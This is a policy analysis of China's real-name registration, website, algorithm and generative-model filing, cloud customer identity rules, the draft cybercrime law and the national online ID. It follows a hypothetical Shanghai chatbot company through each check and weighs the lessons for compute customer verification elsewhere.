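# China's Real-Name Cloud Rules and Algorithm Filing: How Identification Serves Political Control, and What It Means for Compute Verification Elsewhere

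## What it means to identify a customer, a speaker and a model in China

In mainland China, anyone who opens a phone line, registers a domain name or starts a social media account must first prove who they are. Many people and companies that offer a service to the public, from a hobby website to an AI chatbot, must also file a record with a government authority and display the number they receive. The rules began with websites in 2000, spread to phones and social media accounts in the 2010s, and have expanded to algorithms and generative AI models since 2022. Chinese officials say the rules protect against fraud, security threats and harm to children, while human rights groups see them as a means of finding and silencing critics.

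The Chinese rules are also relevant to compute customer verification, a proposal under discussion elsewhere. It would require compute providers (companies that rent out computing power, such as cloud and data-center operators) to establish who their customers are, and some versions would also require them to report large AI training runs. Cloud companies in China already have to identify their customers. How much other countries can learn from this depends on exactly what the Chinese state finds out and what it can then do.

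A small company in Shanghai that wants to put a chatbot online will face three kinds of identification before it gets its first public user. In this example, the company has a dozen employees and owns no servers, so it will rent one in the city. It has not yet decided whether to train its own model or build on a larger firm's.

The company is the cloud provider's customer, and the provider must learn which legal entity is renting the server and who is responsible for it. An official can use that record to find out who controls a machine, but not who uses it or for what.

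The people who use the chatbot are speakers, whether they post in public or only type prompts. The company has already identified itself to the cloud provider, and it may now have to ask its users for identification, creating a record that links what they write to who they are.

Identifying a model means describing it to a regulator (the type of algorithm, its use and its training data) and naming a company responsible for its output. The record does not include users' names.

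A government can require identification of the customer, the speaker or the model without requiring the other two. Police who know which firm rented a server do not know who wrote a particular prompt. A regulator with a model registry can influence how a chatbot handles politics without knowing any user's name.

### Registration, filing and licensing

Real-name registration requires users to prove their legal identity to a provider before receiving a service. Its main legal basis is Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the national legislature passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025. The article covers network access, domain names, landline and mobile phones, information publication and instant messaging. Companies that provide these services must require "true identity information" and turn away users who withhold it, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*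 (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Private firms therefore do the checking, pay for it and hold the results.

Filing (*beian* in Chinese) means placing required information on record with an authority and receiving a number. Licensing goes further, because the authority examines the application and may refuse it. The State Council, China's cabinet, made this distinction in a decree available in English from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, as *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). A commercial service needed a license, which the telecommunications authority had 60 days to approve or reject. A free service needed only a filing. Its operator submitted details of the organization and the person responsible, the web address and a description of the service, and the authority had to issue a number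 if the papers were complete. These rules are from the original decree, which the State Council has since revised with effect from January 20, 2025, according to law firm Han Kun Law Offices' list of new legislation, *新法规目录* (2025).

On paper, then, a filing looks like a receipt. But even in 2000 nobody could lawfully run a free website without the number, and a site about news, education or medicine first needed the consent of the department in charge of that field. The AI rules have stretched the word further. A company may now meet four procedures that are easy to confuse in English:

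- **Website filing**, often called ICP filing, is the record that a website hosted in mainland China needs before it may go online.
- **Algorithm filing** covers recommendation, ranking, synthesis and similar algorithms.
- **Model filing** applies to generative AI services for the public. It involves testing and works as prior approval.
- **Application registration** is a lighter local procedure for services that call a model which another company has already filed.

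The legal duty to file an algorithm or model depends on whether the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities."

The Shanghai company's choice of model determines which of the last two procedures it faces. Nationally, 748 generative AI services had completed model filing by the end of 2025 and 435 applications had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), a regulatory news service's summary of official figures. In Shanghai, registrations now outnumber filings. 第一财经's *上海新增2款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai, reports 207 filed services on September 23, 2026. 界面's *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), from the news site Jiemian, reports 264 registered ones on November 9. The comparison is rough because the dates are almost seven weeks apart, but registration,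 the lighter route, is clearly not rare, and a firm with a dozen employees has good reason to prefer it.

### Nicknames in public, legal names on file

Under real-name registration in China, users can usually show a nickname while the provider holds their legal name. In DigiChina's *Microblog Information Service Management Regulations* (2018), the rule for microblogs such as Weibo is "real name backstage, voluntary front stage." Microblog companies must verify users' identities by means such as an identity document number, a mobile number or, for an organization, its official code. Users who do not supply accurate information must not be allowed to post. Companies must also keep user logs for at least six months.

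A mobile number is enough to identify a user because phone companies have already checked their customers' identities. DigiChina's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* require them to register the true identity of people who open an account. Even if a platform has only a user's number, that number can be matched to a name in the phone company's files.

Other users see the nickname, the platform has the number or the identity document, and the police can ask the platform for what it has. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to public security and national security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Users also have less choice than before about what others see. Since August 2022, providers have had to display users' IP address information, China Daily reported.

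In algorithm filing, too, the state sees more than the public does. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the first public entries with the registry's user manual. The public entries were so general that an outsider could have guessed most of their content. The manual showed that companies also had to name the data sets behind the model, give their sources and upload a security self-assessment, none of which the public can read. Sheehan and Du found no requirement for companies to hand over their code, as some observers had assumed they must.

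### Who does what, and how the rules grew

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for the infrastructure and supervises phone registration and website filing. Communications administrations in each province or major city handle the individual filings under the ministry's website filing measures (工业和信息化部, *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法*, 2005). The company with the chatbot will deal with the Shanghai administration.

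The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, leads on cybercrime and the national online ID. The ID, in force since July 2025, is a state-issued number and certificate that users can use to prove their identity to a platform.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and runs algorithm and model filing. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council set up in 2011 within the Communist Party's propaganda system. In 2014 the State Council put that office in charge of online content, and later laws added cybersecurity, data security and personal data. Since 2018 the CAC has been under the party's Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates," one for the party and one for the state. Unlike most Chinese regulators, it does not publish its internal structure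 or its annual budget. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The CAC thus both enforces users' privacy and polices political content, and outsiders have little means of checking which task drove a given decision.

| Identity | What goes on record | Who receives it first | Lead authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who rents a server or runs a website | Legal name, person responsible, web address | Cloud provider, then the local communications administration | MIIT |
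| Speaker who posts or prompts | Identity document or mobile number, logs | Platform or phone company | CAC for content; MPS for investigations and the online ID |
| Model and the company answerable for it | Company name, algorithm type, training data, self-assessment | CAC | CAC |

China introduced these arrangements in stages. The decree of 2000 set up licensing and filing for websites, and MIIT's predecessor added detailed filing measures in 2005. City governments began requiring real names for bulletin boards, microblogs and online games in 2009, according to *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a critique by the human rights organizations CHRD and ARTICLE 19. The national legislature's standing committee made the requirement national policy in 2012. The Cybersecurity Law of November 2016, in force from June 2017, wrote it into statute.

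Regulators then turned to software. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022) took effect on March 1, 2022 and created algorithm filing. The CAC coordinates their enforcement with the telecommunications, police and market regulators. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), issued by seven bodies including the CAC, MIIT and the MPS, took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

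The dates reflect official ambition more than practice. Rogier Creemers, then a researcher on Chinese media law at Oxford, told the German broadcaster DW in *Targeting people online* (2015) that a decade of attempts at real-name registration had "largely been unsuccessful." He thought that by 2015 the authorities had become more committed to enforcing it.

### Political control and the official purposes

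Political control here means the use of state power to trace speakers, decide who may publish, or shape what may be said about politics. Officials' motives are hard to establish, especially inside a body as closed as the CAC, but it is easier to observe whether a procedure gives them one of these powers.

Tracing speakers requires a verified name, a log that connects the name with an act, and an official who can obtain both. Creemers called identifiability, "the ability to find out who did what from where," the first challenge for any authority that wants to regulate the internet. Chinese law has strengthened all three elements. The decree of 2000 required internet access providers to keep their records for 60 days, and network operators must now keep logs for at least six months. Under the generative AI rules, a company that discovers users breaking the law must act against them, store the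 records and report to the authorities.

A fraud investigator needs the same chain, so the ability to trace people does not by itself show political control. That depends on the offenses people are traced for. The decree of 2000 banned content ranging from obscenity and slander to "subverting State authority" and spreading rumors, so a system that traces people for these offenses covers political speech as well as crime. Even when a violation fell short of a crime, the police or the state security organs could punish it.

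If a service cannot lawfully run without the number, whoever can refuse or cancel it can keep the service offline and so control who may publish. This can happen even where filing looks routine. Under the *Administrative Measures for the Filing of Non-Commercial Internet Information Services* (English text in Sabio, 2025), internet access providers may not connect an unfiled site, and police, state security, press and other agencies can veto a site at its annual review. If the operator then refuses to make the corrections ordered, the communications administration may close the site and cancel its filing.

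China shapes output by regulating the company responsible for the algorithm. Under the 2022 rules, providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and display matching content prominently on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-up windows. The generative AI rules require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values." A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. These duties don't depend on knowing who the user is, so a country could copy China's identity checks on server customers without gaining any control over what chatbots produce.

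The official purposes are more ordinary, and they have some substance. When the CAC tightened the rules on account names in 2015, one of its officials complained of accounts that posed as party disciplinary inspectors or well-known economists to spread false information. *Offensive nicknames pulled from the Internet* (Gao and Cao, 2015) also quoted a law professor who blamed lax registration for online fraud and pornography. The 2022 algorithm rules require providers to protect older users against fraud and forbid them to lead minors into online addiction. The generative AI rules bar companies from collecting more personal data than they need and from unlawfully keeping prompts that reveal who wrote them.

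The online ID can be read both ways. The MPS and the CAC presented the 2024 draft as a privacy measure because users would no longer have to give their names and phone numbers to every platform. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 replied that the design concentrates this information in the hands of the state. Both descriptions can be true, since a user may be safer from a careless or dishonest company but more exposed to the police.

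Critics of identity systems often warn of function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those that justified its introduction. Some Chinese cases fit this definition. In 2015, for example, Creemers expected verified accounts to feed the planned social credit system through links to wider databases on individuals, which goes well beyond stopping impersonators. But the term is less apt where the stated purposes were already very broad. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows authorities to use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, yet Article 1 lists national security and the public interest among the law's aims, and Article 13 forbids using networks to incite subversion or harm the nation's reputation. Police who look up the author of a political post may therefore be doing what the legislature intended, and a ban on other uses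 gives that author little protection.

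## Renting a server in China: identity checks and website filing

The Shanghai company rents its server before it chooses a model. It needs a cloud account and a domain name, and it also needs a filing number because the public will reach the chatbot through a website. Within weeks, the cloud provider, the Shanghai communications administration and the police will each have a record of who runs the site, though none of them will have examined the chatbot.

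### The duty to identify cloud customers

China's most explicit identity rule for cloud providers is in a law against fraud. Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) covers server hosting, space rental (a share of somebody else's server) and cloud services, along with internet access, domain registration and many consumer services. Providers must obtain the customer's real identity when they sign the agreement or confirm the service, and may not serve anyone who withholds it.

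The law defines fraud narrowly, as using telecoms and networks to take other people's property by deception. But the duty to check identity applies to every customer, even when there is no suspicion of fraud. Providers must also watch for customers who use hosting or storage to support fraud, pass on any clues, and help the police collect evidence in fraud cases.

The legislature considered secondary uses of data, at least for banks. Articles 16 and 18 of the anti-fraud law reserve certain bank records for fighting fraud, including the device and location data that banks collect on suspicious customers, unless those customers agree to another use. Article 21 contains no such restriction for cloud customers. Their records still have some protection under Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law, which, in CSET's translation, forbids network operators to pass on personal information without consent.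 But Article 30 requires the same companies to assist the police and state security, so the records are less protected from investigators than from data brokers.

The better-known real-name rule, Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, is less specific and names neither hosting nor cloud services. The amended text took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the news site Huanqiu, and older commentary cites the rule as Article 24. Regulators first order an operator that breaks the rule to correct the failure. If the operator refuses, or the case is serious, Article 64 provides for a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about US$7,400 to US$74,000), and regulators may suspend the business or revoke its license.

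Neither article sets a threshold for computing power, so a student who rents one small virtual machine and a laboratory that rents thousands of AI chips must both identify themselves. Neither article requires a provider to report a large training run or to ask what the customer intends to compute. The MPS's draft cybercrime law of January 2026 would not add a separate identity duty for large AI workloads either.

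### From cloud account to filing number

Article 21 does not specify how a provider should check a customer's identity. The CAC's draft rewrite of the 2000 decree, published in July 2026, would list three ways: the national online ID service, an identity card number, or, for an organization, its unified social credit code (the official number that identifies a registered body). The provider would have to keep the verified information for as long as it supplies the service, and afterwards as the law requires.

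A company that wants a website goes through a more detailed check when it submits its filing through its provider. Alibaba Cloud allows each account to file for only one person or organization. The account does not always need real-name verification, and a company can even file through an individual's account. The name on the filing therefore comes from the documents, regardless of who owns the account. Alibaba must still comply with Article 21 when it rents out the server.

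According to a 2024 version of Alibaba Cloud's guide, a company must supply its own certificates and the identity documents of both its head and the person who manages the internet service. Local authorities may ask for more documents. In a firm with a dozen employees, these two people are likely to be the founder and an engineer, and both will be easy to find if the site causes trouble.

Alibaba Cloud's *Upload documents and complete authenticity verification* says that applicants must photograph their original papers in the latest version of its app, to standards set by MIIT, and go through an authenticity check. They also accept a commitment letter and an agreement on information security management. Alibaba then conducts what it calls an initial review before any official sees the application, according to Alibaba Cloud's *ICP Filing*.

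Once Alibaba has approved the documents, MIIT texts the people responsible for the filing. They must all confirm it within 24 hours or the company has to start the filing again, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Step 3: MIIT text message validation*. The check links the filing to working mobile numbers, which in China are registered to named people.

The Shanghai communications administration then reviews the application. Amazon Web Services, whose Chinese filings go through two local companies, Sinnet and NWCD, says the review usually takes 3 to 20 working days. It estimates one week in Shanghai, two in Beijing and Guangdong, and three in Gansu and Yunnan. MIIT's website filing measures also give the administration 20 working days to issue a number if the papers are complete, or to notify the applicant and give reasons if they are not. The company must show the number at the bottom of its home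 page with a link to the ministry's filing system, where anyone can check it.

Alibaba Cloud gives customers 30 days after the website filing is complete to file with the police, so the site may already be running when the police receive their record. Under the CAC's July draft, the 30 days would start when the service connects to the network. The operator would have to display the police number too, and its internet access provider would have to help with the police filing.

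If the example company charges for the chatbot, it may also need a license, which is required for commercial services. Under these rules, a free trial version on a website could go ahead with only a filing. In the English text of the 2000 decree from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the authority must give written reasons if it refuses a license, and a successful applicant must then take the license to the business registration authority.

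A server used only for training needs none of this paperwork, because the website filing measures apply to sites that people reach through a domain name or a bare IP address. If the company rents chips for three months to train a model and puts nothing online, the provider's customer record may be the only trace of who did the computing. Most of the checks described above are tied to publishing, which matters for anyone who looks to China as a precedent for compute verification.

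### What individuals and firms may publish

Individuals can also file a website. Alibaba Cloud's instructions require them to be at least 16 and require Chinese citizens to use a permanent identity card, although conditions vary with the local administration. The name on the domain registration must match the name on the filing, and the domain must be valid for at least three months, according to a 2024 version of the provider's guide.

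The filing measures distinguish services by whether they are commercial and by topic. They do not give firms a longer list of permitted subjects than individuals. A filing covers only non-commercial services, whoever runs them. The prior-consent rule for news, education and medicine also covers publishing, culture and broadcasting, and operators of online bulletin boards have to submit extra material.

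The topic rule probably restricts individuals more than companies, because individuals are less likely to hold a permit for news or health information. The rule still applies after the site is online. An operator who goes beyond what the filing covers faces a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan, and the administration can close the site and cancel its number if the operator refuses to comply. A person who files a page about hiking and then uses it to report on the local government risks these penalties, even if every report is accurate.

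The rules on personal blogs are less clear. Alibaba Cloud's guidance for individuals says that blogs on a site "cannot be included in the ICP filing information." This could mean an individual may not file a site as a blog, or only that the blog does not appear in the record. The measures themselves do not ban personal blogs.

The Shanghai company should also check the list of topics. If it advertises its chatbot as a tutor or a source of medical advice, it could need consent from the education or health authorities before the website filing, and getting that consent may take longer than the filing itself.

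### How the host becomes the checkpoint

If the company puts its site online without a filing number, the communications administration can order it to file and fine it 10,000 yuan (about US$1,500), then close the site if it refuses. Under Article 24 of the filing measures, the host also faces a 10,000 yuan fine for connecting an unfiled site. That is a small sum for a large cloud firm, but it may exceed what the firm earns from a small customer, so the safe response is to refuse or disconnect the site.

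Officials can act against a site over a missing filing number, whatever the site's subject, without deciding whether its content is illegal. False information in the filing has harsher consequences, since Article 23 provides for closure and cancellation without a period for corrections. An authority that dislikes a site can therefore look for a fault in its paperwork instead of arguing about its content. The same power is useful against a fake bank, and the rules don't show how often authorities use it as a way around disputes over content.

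The host also enforces other agencies' decisions about content. Under Article 27, where the law requires a site to suspend or end its service, the communications administration can close the site on the written opinion of another authorized agency at the same level. The host must then cut the connection immediately. The agency that objects to the content doesn't need access to the server or a relationship with the cloud company.

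Hosts also have duties toward filed sites. They must keep records, report harmful information and supervise customers as MIIT or the local administration requires. They may not submit a customer's filing if they know, or should know, that it contains false information. The "should know" standard gives hosts a reason to look beyond the documents, which helps explain why Alibaba reviews applications before forwarding them.

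The CAC's July 2026 draft would tighten the arrangement, at least in its wording. The basic rule on websites no longer mentions filing. Instead, Article 8 would bar anyone from providing internet information services without approval (*hezhun*) from the telecommunications authority, and Article 14 would require access providers to check the approval number and refuse service without it. Another article would extend the check to network addresses, barring access providers from serving any address registered under a false name or no name.

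射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026), writing in *China Legal Update*, a Japanese law firm's newsletter, do not share the most alarming reading of this change. They regard the draft as keeping the existing framework of licenses and filings while adding duties for services already in operation. They have a point, since an operator without a number is already barred from running a site. But the present measures require the administration to issue a number if the papers are complete. The draft's chapter on setting up a service contains neither that requirement nor a deadline for the decision. If the final rules also omit them, officials will have more room to refuse or delay.

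State media presented approval as a safety measure. In *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), law professor Wang Limei said uniform approval would ensure that providers have basic security systems before they enter the market. Wang noted that these services now include apps and AI agents as well as websites. 第一财经 reported that the draft has 94 articles and would also create a list of seriously untrustworthy operators. Comments on the draft closed on August 2.

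### The draft cybercrime law

The police ministry has proposed changes of its own. On January 31, 2026 it published the draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, with 68 articles and a short official explanation. Articles 11 to 13 restate the real-name duties for three areas and list the ways in which people evade them:

- Article 11 covers phone cards, bank accounts and payment accounts. It forbids forged papers and the trade in cards and accounts.
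- Article 12 covers online publishing, messaging and similar services. It forbids people to use somebody else's identity or business license, to buy or rent accounts, or to use address-switching tools to register accounts in bulk.
- Article 13 covers the infrastructure, including network access, domain names, server hosting and space rental. Customers would have to register their true identity, the installation address and the scope of use.

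The phrase "scope of use" is the closest any of these provisions comes to requiring disclosure of what a rented machine is for, but it is unclear how much it covers. The sentence containing it applies to hosting, yet the specific violations listed afterward all concern network and telephone lines, such as renting a line to someone else or moving it without updating the record. A regulator could interpret the phrase as a duty to declare an AI training project, though nothing in the draft says so. Computing rental is named only in Article 19, which bans anyone from supplying it, or the other services listed there, to people they know are committing crimes online.

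Article 16 would require telecom, financial and internet companies to verify the users of phone cards, bank accounts and online accounts again whenever they notice abnormal activity. They would have to do so more often in places and periods with high cybercrime, if the authorities ask. A user who fails could lose the service but may object, and the provider must restore it if a review clears the user. The Shanghai company's cloud account would presumably count as an online account, so a sudden change in its use could lead to a new request for papers.

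The penalties are higher than those in the current rules and also fall on customers.

| Rule | Who is liable | First level | Refusal or serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing measures, Art. 24 (in force) | Host that connects an unfiled site | 10,000 yuan | No higher level |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 64 (in force) | Operator that fails to require identity | Order to correct | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; possible loss of license |
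| Draft law, Art. 57 | Person or firm that evades real-name rules | One to ten times the illegal gains; up to 200,000 yuan if the gains are small or nil | Up to 15 days' detention as well |
| Draft law, Art. 60 | Provider that fails to re-verify users or prevent crime | Order to correct with a warning, public criticism or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 5 million yuan; possible closure or loss of license |

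Article 57 would also let authorities blacklist anyone punished under it and order companies to restrict that person's services or refuse new cards and accounts. Under Article 60, the managers and staff directly responsible for a provider's serious failure could be personally fined up to 200,000 yuan, twice the maximum in the Cybersecurity Law's real-name rule. The law firm CMS, in *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*, expects regulators to demand significantly more of network operators if the law passes in this form.

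The largest change for hosts may be in Article 39. Companies that offer server hosting, space rental or cloud services would have to detect and block illegal information, websites and apps, as well as malicious code, botnets and illegally established virtual private networks (VPNs, which carry traffic through an encrypted connection). Failure would fall under Article 60. Providers would have to check what customers do with their machines as well as who they are. Since Chinese law counts incitement to subvert the state as illegal information, the duty would cover political content as well as fraud.

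The ministry explains the draft as a response to organized crime, in which different groups supply fraudsters with phone cards and accounts, technical support, customers and payment channels. It argues that prosecuting individual cases has not stopped this trade, so regulators need to act earlier and cut off the supply. It calls service providers the "first line of defense." The argument is coherent, and much of the draft, such as the rules on emergency payment stops for victims, has no obvious political use.

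In *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance*, Human Rights Watch accepts that the draft law addresses real crimes, such as fraud and child pornography, and that many of its rules already exist, but objects to how it combines them. Stronger identification across telecoms, internet services and banks would make it easier to trace a person from one platform to another, while offenses such as "disrupting online order" are vague enough to cover legitimate speech. The organization also warns that the police could use blacklists to punish dissidents, who would have no clear way to get off them.

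The text supports the complaint about blacklists, because Article 57 contains no procedure for removal or appeal. The criticism is only partly right for suspended services, because Article 16 lets users object. But they would have to object to the company that suspended them, which would risk a fine if it restored service to the wrong person.

In *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research organization in Washington, Nie (2026) sees fraud as a pretext for eliminating anonymity and argues that the draft prohibits VPNs and encrypted messaging because of what they can do, whatever the user's intent. The draft's wording is narrower. Article 12 penalizes address switching when someone uses it to get around registration checks and open accounts in large numbers. Article 14 bans tools that evade supervision if provincial or higher police,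 together with other regulators, have designated them. Officials could still designate an ordinary VPN, so Nie's worry is reasonable as a forecast of how they might use the power.

Nie makes a stronger point about procedure. The police could impose fines and 15 days' detention as administrative penalties, without a prosecutor or a trial. Companies facing fines of up to 5 million yuan would probably block more than the law requires. A cloud provider, for example, cannot easily tell a harmless political essay from a prohibited one, and would lose little money by closing a small customer's account.

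China Law Translate, which publishes translations of Chinese legislation, has also analyzed the draft. Its article covers the main new provisions and the concerns about online surveillance, censorship and jurisdiction over conduct abroad, according to *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, an entry on NPC Observer, a site that follows the national legislature.

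The bill has moved slowly. NPC Observer shows it as a backup item in each of the legislature's annual plans from 2021 to 2025. As of February 16, 2026, the site listed it as "Planned" and recorded no deliberation. Public comment closed on March 2, and on March 6 Nie expected enactment by late 2027. Until the bill is enacted, the anti-fraud law, the Cybersecurity Law and the filing measures govern what a cloud provider must check.

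### How the checks fail

The offenses in the MPS draft are a fair guide to how people get past identity checks, since a ministry has little reason to ban things that nobody does. The simplest case is a borrowed identity, where someone lends or sells the use of their name. The provider sees genuine documents that belong to a real person, so they pass even a careful check.

A customer can also sell an account after passing the identity check. The provider then knows who opened the account but not who uses it. Repeated verification is meant to counter this, and it should catch buyers who cannot reach the original owner. It will do less when the owner is willing to help each time.

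Shell companies provide another kind of cover, since each has a valid license and a legal representative who may know little about what it does. The anti-fraud law tells business registration authorities to look closely at companies suspected of false registration. In the CCTV report on the CAC's draft, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences complained that offenders often switch to another shell company and continue, and saw the proposed list of untrustworthy operators as a remedy. The list will work only if officials can connect a new company with the people behind the old one.

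In its explanation, the ministry says that criminals use large numbers of illicit cards, accounts and lines, but it gives no figures and does not say how many of the false identities got past a cloud provider, so the failure rate of the providers' checks is unknown. It seems clear that the checks work best on people who do not try to evade them. A fraudster who plans ahead can pay to use somebody else's name, whereas an ordinary person who sets up a website and later criticizes an official has usually filed it under their own name.

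Website operators can avoid much of the procedure without false papers by hosting abroad. A site on a server outside mainland China does not need a website filing, although Alibaba Cloud tells customers that such a site still needs the police filing. The foreign host may have its own identity rules, but it is not part of the Chinese filing system and has no duty to check for a filing number. The authorities' main remedy is to block the site under Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law, which provides for technical measures to stop prohibited information from abroad. To do that, they have to identify the content as prohibited, whereas they can act against a site in China just because it has no filing number.

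## Identifying the users: real-name accounts and the national online ID

The Shanghai company now has a server, a domain name and a filing number. The authorities know who runs its site, but nothing yet about the people who will use its chatbot. The company has to identify its users itself, and it has two main ways to do so. It can ask for a mobile phone number, as most Chinese platforms do, or accept the national online ID, which the police ministry runs.

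### From a chatbot account to an identity card

The Cybersecurity Law's real-name rule covers publishing and messaging, and it is unclear whether typing questions into a chatbot counts as either. The 2022 rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, are more specific. Article 9 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (AGORA) requires providers to verify their users' real identities and bars them from offering publishing services to unverified users. They may use mobile numbers, identity card numbers, unified social credit codes or the state's online identity service.

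The duty falls on whoever offers the service, so a company cannot avoid it by building on another firm's model. The article is less clear about private use. Its first half covers all users, but the only service it tells providers to withhold is publishing. The company could argue that someone who asks for a recipe in a private chat need not prove their identity. But it would gain little from this argument, because asking for a phone number is easy and the company must act against users who break the law.

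Phone numbers became the usual proof of identity after a regulation on mobile apps confirmed that they satisfied the real-name rule, according to *A Deep Dive into China’s Network ID Proposal*, an analysis by Gong and Qu, two lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird. The China Media Project, a research group, found that some sites also request an identity card number and that Huawei's cloud software requests a face scan.

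Suppose a user in Chengdu signs up with a nickname and a mobile number, then confirms the number by entering a code the company texts to the phone. The company holds the nickname, the number and a log of prompts, while the phone company holds the name and identity document behind the number. Neither company knows who wrote a given prompt, but the police can find out by asking both. The identity card carries an 18-digit number that belongs to one person for life. Chinese citizens also use the card to open bank accounts and buy train tickets, according to *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* in the newsletter The East is Read, so the police could extend their search to those records.

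A texted code shows only that someone has the phone, who may have borrowed or bought it. Officials call this real-name registration without real-person verification, and they present the national online ID as a remedy.

### How the national online ID works

The police ministry had been working on the idea for a decade. The China Media Project reports that the ministry filed patents in 2015 and 2016 and put a pilot app in Apple's store in June 2023. Regulators had begun writing the service into other rules before the app appeared. The first draft of the deep synthesis rules, issued in January 2022 and translated by DigiChina that year, lists no verification methods, but the final text names the state service as one.

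Six departments issued the 16-article National Online Identity Authentication Public Service Management Measures in May 2025, and the measures took effect on July 15. Anyone with a valid Chinese identity document can apply for an online ID, as can residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan with the right travel or residence papers. Foreigners need a permanent residence card, so a foreign student with only a passport cannot enroll. Children under 14 need a parent or guardian to apply for them, and applicants aged 14 to 17 need one to supervise.

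Applicants enroll through a phone app, now called "Digital Identity." When Gong and Qu tested the pilot version, it collected the applicant's name, face, identity document number and mobile number. They understood why the service needed a document number but questioned why it also needed a phone number.

The applicant then receives a network number and a network certificate. The number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person but does not reveal their name or identity card number. The certificate is the credential that carries the number. Gong and Qu compare the network number to an identity card number and the certificate to the card itself.

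If the Shanghai company connects to the service, the user in Chengdu can sign up with the online ID instead of a phone number. The state platform checks the credential and tells the company whether the person passed. Under Article 8, the platform may send only that result, unless a law requires the company to hold identity details and the user agrees. According to Gong and Qu, the company does not receive the network number, so it cannot use the number to follow a person across services. Tsinghua University professor Zheng Fang says each check works only once, so a thief gains nothing by copying it. The Yangcheng Evening News compiled Zheng's remarks from the social media accounts of the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau and state television.

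The state platform receives more information than the company does. It holds the enrollment data, and to answer each check it must identify both the person and the service making the request. The measures do not specify whether it keeps a record of each check, or for how long. It probably keeps one, because the company would hold neither a name nor a phone number, and without a record somewhere the police could not trace the account, which would defeat the purpose of the real-name system.

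| Who | User signs up by phone | User signs up with the online ID |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Mobile number, account, logs | Result of the check, account, logs |
| Phone company | Name and document behind the number | Nothing new |
| Police ministry | Nothing until it asks | Enrollment data; which service asked about whom |

The police could already obtain a user's name from the phone company, but the online ID makes this faster. It could also give the ministry a single list of the services a person has joined. The list would not include prompts or posts, which the police would still have to get from the company that runs each service.

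Enrollment in the online ID is voluntary, and platforms can choose whether to connect to it. Government departments that use the service must keep other ways to prove identity, and platforms must treat users who choose another method equally. Platforms may not demand identity details from someone who has passed the online ID check unless a law requires it or the user consents. Identification is still compulsory, so a user who declines the online ID has to give the company a phone number or an identity document instead.

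Use has grown quickly from a low base. Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025) put enrollment at 6 million in May 2025, with 12.5 million checks completed. By July 2026, 40 million people had enrolled and the system had completed 280 million checks, according to the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau, and more than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites had connected to it. WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and Douyin accept the ID for login.

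Even so, 40 million is less than 4 percent of China's 1.1 billion internet users, and the total comes to only seven checks per enrolled person. A company with a dozen employees would still need its phone-number login for users who haven't enrolled, so it has little reason to build a second system yet unless a regulator asks for one.

### Less data for companies, more for the police

The ministry defends the service on privacy grounds. An official told China Daily that its primary goal was to protect personal information and that people could now identify themselves "anonymously" (Wang, 2025, *New measure to ensure online safety*). Here, "anonymously" means without revealing their identity to the platform.

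The national online ID addresses a real problem, the theft of personal data. In 2020 hackers took the private details of more than 500 million people through Weibo, according to the China Media Project, and criminals sell such data on the messaging app Telegram. If a chatbot company never receives a user's phone number, it cannot leak that number. The ID service can also tell a platform that a user is a minor or an older person, so the platform doesn't have to collect an identity card.

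It is harder to establish how much less data platforms now collect. Lin Wei, the president of a law university in Chongqing, put the reduction at 89 percent across 67 sites and apps, in an article that the police ministry reportedly published. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) repeats the figure without giving a method. The figure could refer to the number of fields in a sign-up form or to the volume of records stored, and it doesn't cover what the state collects.

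Some users of the app complained that they still had to link other personal information after using the ID, according to *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification* (Huang, 2025), an article in the business magazine Caixin. A platform may want a phone number for another reason, such as contacting the user, and the rules let it ask for consent. Gong and Qu argue that platforms should delete the old numbers of users who switch to the ID, since the numbers are no longer needed for verification. Otherwise these users' details would be stored in two places.

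The app also relies on private companies. Huang lists software components from Baidu, the facial recognition company Cloudwalk and others, for tasks such as capturing faces and analyzing crashes. Pei Zhiyong of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin told Caixin that government apps commonly use outside suppliers to save money, but that each additional data collector raises the risk of a leak.

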